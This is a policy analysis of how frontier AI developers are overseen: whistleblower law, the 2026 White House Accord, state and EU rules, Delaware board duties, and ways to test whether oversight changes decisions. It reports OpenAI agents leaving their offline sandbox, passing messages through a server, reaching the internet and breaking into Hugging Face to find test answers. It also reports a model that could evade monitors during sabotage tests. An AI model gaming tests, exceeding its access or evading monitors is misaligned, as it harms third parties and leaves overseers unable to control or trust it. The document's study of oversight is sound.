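California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour should qualify, but a network engineer who happens to notice that a model has reached the internet might not. The law's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention contractors.

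To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report the danger before any harm occurs, but a concern about a smaller accident may not be protected.

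The recipient matters as well.

| Who hears the concern | Does SB 53 protect the disclosure? |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Yes |
| A federal authority | Yes |
| A manager with authority over the employee | Yes |
| A colleague who is also covered and can investigate or fix the problem | Yes |
| OpenAI's SSC or Anthropic's LTBT | Unclear, because the law doesn't name such bodies |
| An embedded assessor | Not listed |
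| A journalist | Not listed |

It is unclear whether the SSC has authority over employees, because its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, while the employees work for the company. A court might well decide that it does, given its power to halt a release. But an employee shouldn't have to make that legal argument before calling the committee's chair.

Korbak and Balesni probably held jobs that SB 53 covers. But the law probably wouldn't have protected Korbak even if OpenAI had fired him only for talking to METR, because METR is a private organisation. He would have a stronger case if he could show that OpenAI really fired him for warning a manager.

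If an employee showed in court that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. A vague reference to lost trust would probably not meet that standard.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, but anyone accused in a report does not receive it or the response to it.

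The quarterly rule partly fixes the weakness in Anthropic's policy, because directors must see reports even if the RSO considers them minor, but it is too slow to help with most launches. If an employee reports a problem the day after a quarterly briefing, the directors might not hear about it for three months, and the model could be on sale by then.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any job who tell the government or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Because Anthropic sold shares to the public, its staff should have federal protection when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. Neither law does much for an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but can't point to anything illegal.

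A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even if no law has been broken, and let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. If it doesn't pass before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

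### Reporting a concern that involves confidential data

Suppose an engineer discovers that her team ran a biological-misuse test six times and reported only the one run the model passed. The evidence is transcripts that contain dangerous instructions. If she sends them to a lawyer or copies them to her own laptop, she commits a real security breach, and the company could fire her for it.

An employee who finds a safety problem should be able to report it without moving the files that document it. She could give the files' location and the dates of the relevant runs to an intake officer in internal audit, who reports to the board's safety committee.

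| Deadline | What the company does | What the reporter learns |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The intake officer preserves the files and checks for an upcoming launch | A case number, and confirmation that the files are safe |
| 24 hours | The committee's chair receives a summary without the dangerous details | Confirmation that the chair has it |
| 3 days | The committee appoints an investigator who had no part in the decision | Who will investigate, with a chance to object |
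| 30 days, then monthly | The investigator updates the committee | Progress, and any action taken |
| 60 days | The investigator gives the committee a written finding | The conclusion, the reasons for it, and how to appeal |

If the company planned to launch the model next week, the deadlines would have to be shorter, and the intake officer should ask whether the allegation, if true, could change the release decision. If it could, the launch should wait until the committee has looked at the evidence. Checking whether a team ran a test six times, for example, might take an afternoon.

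The investigator needs permission to read the transcripts and enough expertise to understand them. That may mean borrowing a biologist from another team or hiring one from outside, provided nobody accused in the report chooses the biologist. If the report accuses a committee member, the intake officer should leave that member out. If it accuses the intake officer, the engineer needs another way to reach the chair.

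The employee who reported the concern may not be allowed to see everything the investigator finds, but the company can still tell her whether the team hid five failed runs and whether it has repeated the test. "We have taken appropriate action" isn't enough, because she can't tell from it whether to appeal or go to the attorney general.

An employee who has reported a concern should also be free to give her case number to an embedded assessor, who could then ask the committee about the case without her revealing anything confidential. The company would need to put this permission in writing, with a promise that using it doesn't break any policy on sensitive information. An agreement like Apollo's would need an exception for such a conversation.

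The hardest part of protecting employees who report safety concerns is protecting their jobs afterwards. For a year after a report, the company could be required to give the committee written reasons and evidence before firing the employee who made it. If she reported anonymously, only the intake officer would know that the rule applied, and only if she had given the officer her name. Some employees who expect to be fired will file a report to protect themselves, so the committee should allow a dismissal when the evidence supports it, even if the report turns out to be right.

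## Legal duties and who can enforce them

A company that voluntarily creates an oversight role can usually abolish it, unless a law requires the company to keep the role, and few laws do yet. Most rules for AI developers require a company to describe how it governs itself but let it decide how strict that governance should be.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page text. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the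 controls, and an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

This design is fairly good on paper because it gives both the internal team and the outside auditor a route to the board. But a lot depends on the word "independent", which the Accord doesn't define. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord doesn't specify who may do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. A firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently also assess them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules on who does this work. Both auditors' firms sell audits and could gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, but both are right that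 these rules are missing.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. According to Stan, they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The auditor could therefore be hired a month before there are any standards to audit against, and has no deadline for finishing. The board committee is also supposed to meet by 31 January to review compliance, but it may have very little to review by then. The White House says only that each company "will aim" to hold this meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

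Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the Accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the Accord gives the task force no penalty to impose.

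Older laws might help a little. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of the task force's leaders. The commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised an independent audit it never had, but it probably wouldn't pursue one that hired a lenient auditor.

### California, New York and Illinois

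Besides protecting some whistleblowers, California's SB 53 requires developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. It must cover, among other things, how the developer uses outside assessors and what "internal governance practices" ensure that staff follow the framework. The law doesn't specify those practices, so a company could have a safety officer with a veto or just a committee that meets every few months.

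Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework that a safety officer will approve every release, the state's attorney general can enforce that promise. Developers can limit their liability by promising less in their frameworks. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so the attorney general may not be able to enforce promises that appear only in the policy. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

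Because SB 53 does not require an audit, the attorney general has to rely mainly on incident reports, company documents and employees who speak up to find violations. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are valuable because they cover models the public has never seen. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

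New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on developers of the same size. It sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, while California allows 15 days.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has escaped the developer's control and caused a death. The developer must tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. If more people are in imminent danger, California requires the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

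If a model breaks into another company's computers and nobody gets hurt, California may not require the developer to report it. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can also trigger the duty to report, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An overseer who relied on these reports could fail to learn about many of the near misses that would be most useful for preventing an accident.

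Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require this. A yearly audit could catch a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it, which California would struggle to detect. But if developers can choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will have the same problem Gujarat had before its reforms.

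The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Bad publicity or a court order to comply would probably worry it more than a fine. Congress could remove these duties, and Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI laws.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

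The code is more specific than the state laws about who should do what. Under its eighth commitment, a company must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for managing it, and for assuring the board that the risk management works. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company must report the results of this assurance to its board or an equivalent body, but may choose who provides it. An internal audit unit would satisfy the commitment, and an outside firm might too. The code also requires the company to give the people with these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has no published guarantee of getting these resources.

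Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception may be necessary while there are so few evaluators, but a company with demanding security rules could use it fairly often.

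Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

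The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, not the code, but a company that signs the code and ignores it loses its easiest defence. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how readily it will use them. The powers may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally and never puts on the European market. SB 53 does require a summary of the risks in that case.

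### What directors must do under Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what duties directors owe the companies. Since the *Caremark* decision in 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. They can breach this duty by never setting up a system for reporting and controlling risk, or by consciously ignoring the information it produces.

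*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what the first kind of failure looks like. A shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after its listeria outbreak killed three people. The company had a sanitation manual and commissioned occasional outside audits, but its board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no requirement that managers report problems to it. Managers had received several alarming reports in the years before the deaths, but the board's minutes showed no sign that it had heard about them. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream.

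Under the court's reasoning about the manual and the audits, an AI developer that hires an outside auditor, as the Accord asks, must also have a reliable way to get the auditor's findings to the board.

In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't discuss it regularly, and managers sent it safety information when they chose to. After the first crash, the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families received nothing from this suit because shareholders bring such claims on the company's behalf.

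Most of these claims fail long before that. The *Caremark* judge called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law. A shareholder who wants to sue usually starts by requesting company records, and since 2025 Delaware has largely limited these to formal board documents. The shareholder must then give specific reasons why at least half of the board couldn't fairly decide whether the company should sue. The usual reason is that those directors face a substantial likelihood of being liable themselves. To show that, the shareholder needs facts suggesting bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, because carelessness or a bad outcome is not enough.

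A board that has a safety committee, regular briefings and careful minutes will therefore usually win, even if the system failed to catch the problem. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gives its directors such a defence, and a strong one. If two employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack and nobody told the directors, the directors would probably not be liable. A shareholder would have a much better case if the minutes showed that the committee had received the warning and done nothing. This gives directors some reason not to ask too many questions, although a board that never asks any can face liability, as Blue Bell's did.

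Another difficulty is that launching a risky model may be legal. Delaware's courts are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring legal violations than for accepting business risks. After hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds in 2020, shareholders alleged that its board had gone about two years without a report on cybersecurity. The court agreed that cybersecurity was critical to the business but dismissed the case, partly because the shareholders hadn't shown that the company broke any law.

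The state laws could change this. A developer that ignores its own SB 53 framework is breaking the law, and a director who knowingly lets that continue is in a much weaker position than SolarWinds' directors were. SB 53 may therefore affect boards most through the shareholder suits it makes possible, rather than through a $1 million fine. No Delaware court appears to have decided such a case about an AI developer. Anthropic's sale of shares in November greatly increased the number of people who could bring one.

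In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that a company's officers, like its directors, have a duty of oversight, within their own areas. If Anthropic's RSO counts as an officer, this duty would include reporting serious safety problems to the board.

Shareholders are an odd group to rely on for public safety because they can sue only over harm to the company. Other people have to use other laws. Duball mentions a class action over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI breached California's computer-crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also enforce the conditions they set for OpenAI's restructuring, but these don't apply to other developers.

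### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body of their own, apparently to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea comes from an essay published in July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Rubio-Licht reports that he proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and that the companies have discussed having the new body test advanced models before deployment.

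FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It works because the government backs it. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel them, and expulsion largely ends their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

A body without government oversight would have none of this unless its members agreed to it by contract. They could, for instance, promise not to release a model that fails a test, and to pay a large sum if they break the promise. But a company could refuse to join, and the least careful developers would have the most reason to. Three competitors that agree on when to release products also risk breaking antitrust law.

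### Self-regulation or a public regulator

The best argument for self-regulation is expertise. An industry body could draw on the developers' own testers and change its tests within weeks of discovering that models can cheat on them, while a legislature might take years. There may also be no federal alternative soon, because Trump still opposes legislation and Congress is deadlocked, according to Duball.

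Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its inspections are demanding, and many people credit the institute with making the plants safer. But every operator belongs to it, its grades affect what they pay for insurance, and a federal regulator can shut down a plant. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with no such pressure. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. As described so far, the AI companies' plan looks more like Responsible Care.

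Industry leaders may also be reluctant to admit that safety sometimes costs money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after signing the Accord that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". A standards body whose members shared this view would find it hard to delay a launch.

A public regulator could compel companies to give it access and punish them for what it finds, whereas METR and Apollo Research depend on an invitation from the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that OpenAI supports, would partly achieve this by requiring developers to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. But a regulator would struggle to match the developers' salaries, and it can come to depend on the companies it regulates. The US aviation regulator had strong legal powers over Boeing but still let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the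 737 MAX.

The federal government already has some access to developers' models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a June order inviting developers to give the government access to certain models 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this voluntary system now works like licensing, with the president deciding in near-total secrecy when companies may release their models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

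If the think tank is right, this is a poor model for a regulator, because nobody can check whether it stopped a launch for safety reasons or as a political favour. A regulator needs published standards, a law that sets out its powers, and courts that can overrule it.

The two approaches can also be combined. An industry body could write the technical tests and update them quickly, while a public regulator approved them, required every large developer to take part, and sent in its own staff when it doubted the results. FINRA works roughly this way. If the companies launch their body without a public regulator, they should at least give outsiders a majority on its board and publish every failed test, omitting only the dangerous details.

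In the table, a dash marks a missing detail.

| Rule | Duty | Enforcer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Internal team, outside auditor and independent board committee | Nobody | None |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
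| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Independent audit every year from 2028 | – | – |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the code, assign responsibilities, report to the board and use outside evaluators | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | A working system for telling the board about central risks, and a response to warnings | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Damages paid to the company, often by insurers |
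| Planned standards body | Possibly testing before deployment | The body itself | – |

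## Checking whether oversight changes decisions

The fact that a committee has never blocked a launch doesn't show whether it changes decisions, because it may approve whatever it sees, or it may be so strict that staff fix every serious fault before it meets.

Suppose a committee reviews 10 models a year, and each has a 20% chance of a serious fault when its builders first think it is ready. The builders know the committee is strict, so they find and fix nine out of ten of these faults before review. Each model then has only a 2% chance of reaching the committee with a serious fault. Even if the committee vetoes every faulty model, about 82% of years will pass without a veto, compared with 100% for an idle committee. An outsider who thought a committee was equally likely to be strict or idle, and then saw a year without vetoes, should raise the probability that it is idle only from 50% to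 55%.

A launch that critics opposed doesn't prove much about oversight either. A March 2026 article in Just Security cites OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as an example of weak internal accountability, because the company added mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. The article is right that outsiders can't see the committee's decisions. But the committee may have found the features safe enough, or decided they were outside its remit.

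### Better signs than vetoes

The most direct evidence that oversight changes decisions is a difference between what the company planned before a review and what it did afterwards, such as a delay, a narrower launch or an extra safeguard. Somebody has to save the original plan before the review starts, or the company can later describe any change as its own idea. Written reviews make the comparison easier. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received a second version of the report three weeks after the first, and published an appendix on how its own two reviews differed. Such a comparison can't prove that the reviewer caused a change, because staff may have meant to make it anyway.

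Each of an overseer's findings should have a deadline and a retest. Suppose a company closes 18 of 20 findings on time, but retests show that six of the fixes don't work. The company has closed 90% of the findings but fixed only 60%. Companies can close a finding by writing a new policy, whether or not that fixes the problem, so the share of findings that pass a retest is a better measure than the share closed on time.

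Incidents that the overseer missed are harder to dismiss. For each serious incident, it helps to know who noticed it first and when the overseer learned of it. A company with poor monitoring will report few incidents, so a low count is reassuring only if the company also finds plenty of near misses.

A log of refused requests shows what information an overseer was denied, but an empty log means little if the overseer rarely asked for anything. A lack of recorded dissents is also hard to interpret, because members may settle their differences before they vote. But if five members agree on every difficult release for years, they are probably not reviewing the releases carefully.

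### Who decided what at OpenAI in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they had found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own detection system caught the intrusion.

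Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the accompanying technical report, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The date OpenAI restarted its largest training run comes from Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is publicly known to have decided | The SSC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
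| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet | No known decision | Unknown |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the hacking test and let it continue | On-call staff | Unknown |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after agents had crashed a server | Not public | Unknown |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, linked its agents to the attack and disclosed this | Not public | Oversaw the later review and received briefings |
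| By 22 July | OpenAI paused, then partly restored, staff access to a long-running model | Not public | Unknown |
| 7 August | OpenAI found that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Not public | Unknown |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Not public, though the chief scientist briefed reporters | Unknown |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted its largest training run | Not public | Unknown |
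| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | Not public | Unknown |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not public | Unknown |
| 28 September | OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public, though the head of safety systems explained it | Unknown |
| 9 and 18 November | OpenAI announced its Control Room stopping system and its three-stage safety rules | Not public | Unknown |

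OpenAI's leadership normally decides on releases, so readers can guess some of the missing names. The SSC's part is harder to guess. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that it was reviewing the attack "with oversight from" the committee and briefing it regularly on new controls. The technical report says the investigation went through OpenAI's established safety governance processes. Neither source describes any decision the committee made or says whether it knew about the earlier warnings. Kolter's testimony about delays doesn't help, because he gave it in May, before any of these events except perhaps the earliest warnings.

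Investigators may eventually supply some of the missing information. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the attack, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Applying the signs to OpenAI

OpenAI paused some training twice and held back two models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is decent evidence that staff could still stop a launch by objecting, but it doesn't show whether the SSC insisted on the delay or heard about it afterwards.

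The August pause is also hard to attribute to one cause. OpenAI linked it to both the attack and Astra's hacking ability, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of research jobs stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Whoever ordered the pause, a delay to research is more convincing evidence that the company changed its decisions than a new policy would be.

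Astra's release deserves more scrutiny than the delays. OpenAI released the model 27 days after finding that it might reach the critical threshold. Not For Private Gain points out that the company's framework called for an update before any model reached that threshold, and that OpenAI had designated Astra as critical without making one. The company worked out the safeguards as it went along, though they were substantial. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

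OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra behaved better than its predecessor in alignment tests but was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and could sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI responded by monitoring all external use of the model with tools. Somebody had to judge that the better behaviour and extra monitoring made up for the model's greater ability to evade monitors. The SSC exists to check judgements like this, but the overview doesn't say who made this one or whether anybody disagreed.

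OpenAI's record on resolving findings is mixed. In August it announced that staff were expected to pause a job if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was a false alarm. About a month later, staff took two and a half hours to stop the training job in which an agent had reached the internet. If that alert was in the most serious category, they missed the new deadline by two hours. OpenAI had set the 30-minute rule before it had a reliable way of following it. It had also said in August that it was building tools to halt tests across the company, and according to its *Safety* page, it announced Control Room 75 days later, on 9 November.

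Missed incidents are the worst part of the record. Someone at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet nearly eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using a software server as a message board. When the server crashed a week later, the leaders handling the response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though the technical report from the same day says only that they "could have".

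If the company's own leaders didn't know about the message board, the SSC would have needed direct access to the alerts, or to the people reading them, to learn about it. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings, and the OpenAI Foundation says Christiano will observe the board without a vote, but neither would have learned about the message board that way.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this attack. The monitors should therefore do well on it, and the next unfamiliar incident will be a better test.

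*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes another July case, which went better. OpenAI let some staff use a model built for very long tasks and monitored what it did. The model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI cut off access, studied the failures and added new tests before restoring limited use. Monitoring during staff use changed a decision without anyone needing to veto a release.

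### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report let outsiders directly check an internal judgement. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report as a 186-page document covering three kinds of catastrophic risk, with misalignment worked out most formally. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as of 15 July.

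METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

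The reasons matter more than the rating here, because a limit on capability disappears as models improve. A scorecard that recorded only whether the outsider agreed would omit those reasons and count this as a success for Anthropic's internal process. If the same methods produce another rating of "low" for a much stronger model, METR's agreement from October will be no reason to believe it.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reviewer with only the public report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, which is a good argument for giving reviewers the private version.

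The review came 97 days after the date it assessed, too late to change any decision Anthropic based on the original rating, though it could still affect later ones. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models about six weeks after METR published, but there appears to be no public evidence that the review contributed to this. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what it changed in response to each of METR's criticisms.

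### Risk officers in American banks

Banks have had risk officers for much longer than AI developers have, and enough banks have got into trouble that economists can compare results. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) covers more than 70 large, publicly listed companies that own US banks, from 1995 to 2010.

They scored each one on the strength and independence of its risk management. Part of the score depended on the chief risk officer, including whether the officer was a senior executive, was among the five best-paid, and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. The rest depended on the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether any of its independent members had banking experience.

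Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured extreme losses by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was followed by smaller extreme losses and better returns on assets the next year.

A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer's standing might be a result of the bank's caution rather than a cause of it. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of differences that don't change, such as a lasting culture of caution. The comparison doesn't help if a new chief executive gives the risk officer more power and cuts risky lending in the same year.

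Even so, the study suggests that an outsider can learn something from crude public facts about rank and pay. An AI developer could easily disclose what its safety officer earns compared with its head of research. Share prices would be a poor measure of the results, though, because a developer's shares could rise right up to a disaster, and most of the people harmed wouldn't own any.

### Meta's Oversight Board

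Meta's Oversight Board has a much longer public record than any AI safety committee. Since 2020 it has reviewed Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta promised to obey its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but can reject its policy recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) and *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) argue that other companies can learn from the board. All the writers serve on it, so they have a reason to want it to look successful. However, the board publishes enough for outsiders to judge its success.

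In 2021 the board ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. The board wrote that Facebook had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions and had only partly answered two others. It upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook couldn't leave it open-ended. Facebook then limited it to two years. Readers could therefore see what the board had asked for, what it didn't get, and how the decision changed.

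The board also tracks whether Meta follows its recommendations, separating those Meta has shown it carried out from those it only says it carried out. An AI safety committee could make the same distinction with almost no extra work.

The board's main weakness is that it can overrule Meta about individual posts but not about policies that affect millions. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but it had no power to block them. A safety committee that reviews only releases would have a similar problem, since the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

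### A test for any developer

Outsiders such as journalists, investors or legislators could send the following questions to any AI developer. Each calls for a document or a number, because almost any company can truthfully say that it takes oversight seriously.

| Question | What to ask for | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the last major release? | The dated approval, with names and the exact model version | The company mentions only its "governance process" |
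| What did the review change? | The launch plan before the review, and the final one | No differences in a year |
| How often does the overseer object? | Reviews, delays and overrides over the past four quarters | A number of delays without the number of reviews |
| Do fixes work? | Findings, deadlines, closing dates and retest results | The team that caused the problem confirms its own fix |
| What did the overseer miss? | For each serious incident, who found it first and when the overseer heard | The overseer learned about it from the news |
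| How fast can staff stop a model? | Times from alert to stop in recent incidents and drills | A target with no measured times |
| What couldn't the overseer see? | Requests made, refused and answered late | No requests at all |
| Do members disagree? | The number of dissents, with reasons where safe to publish | No dissents over many difficult decisions |
| Does the overseer have enough help? | Its budget, full-time staff and hours spent on each review | Part-time members with no staff of their own |
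| Has an outsider checked the evidence? | The outsider's report, with a statement on whether redactions affected its conclusions | The company chose which evidence to show and won't say what it left out |

Some of these documents already exist. METR put a one-sentence statement about redactions at the start of its report on four developers in early 2026. OpenAI must publish an annual report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain calls for it to include specific figures for the SSC's staff and funding so outsiders can track them over time.

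A developer will have good reasons to withhold some details, such as how an attacker got past its monitors, but it should still be able to give the dates and counts. An assessor could reasonably score the test by giving one point for a document or number, half a point for an answer with no evidence, and nothing for a refusal without a reason. The total matters less than whether it improves from year to year, and a company shouldn't lose points because its honest answers are embarrassing.

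An outsider who can get only one answer should ask when the overseer learned about the company's last serious incident. A date reveals no trade secrets, and an outsider can compare it with the company's published account of the incident. In OpenAI's case, the date would show whether the SSC knew about the agents' message board before the company resumed the tests on 7 July.
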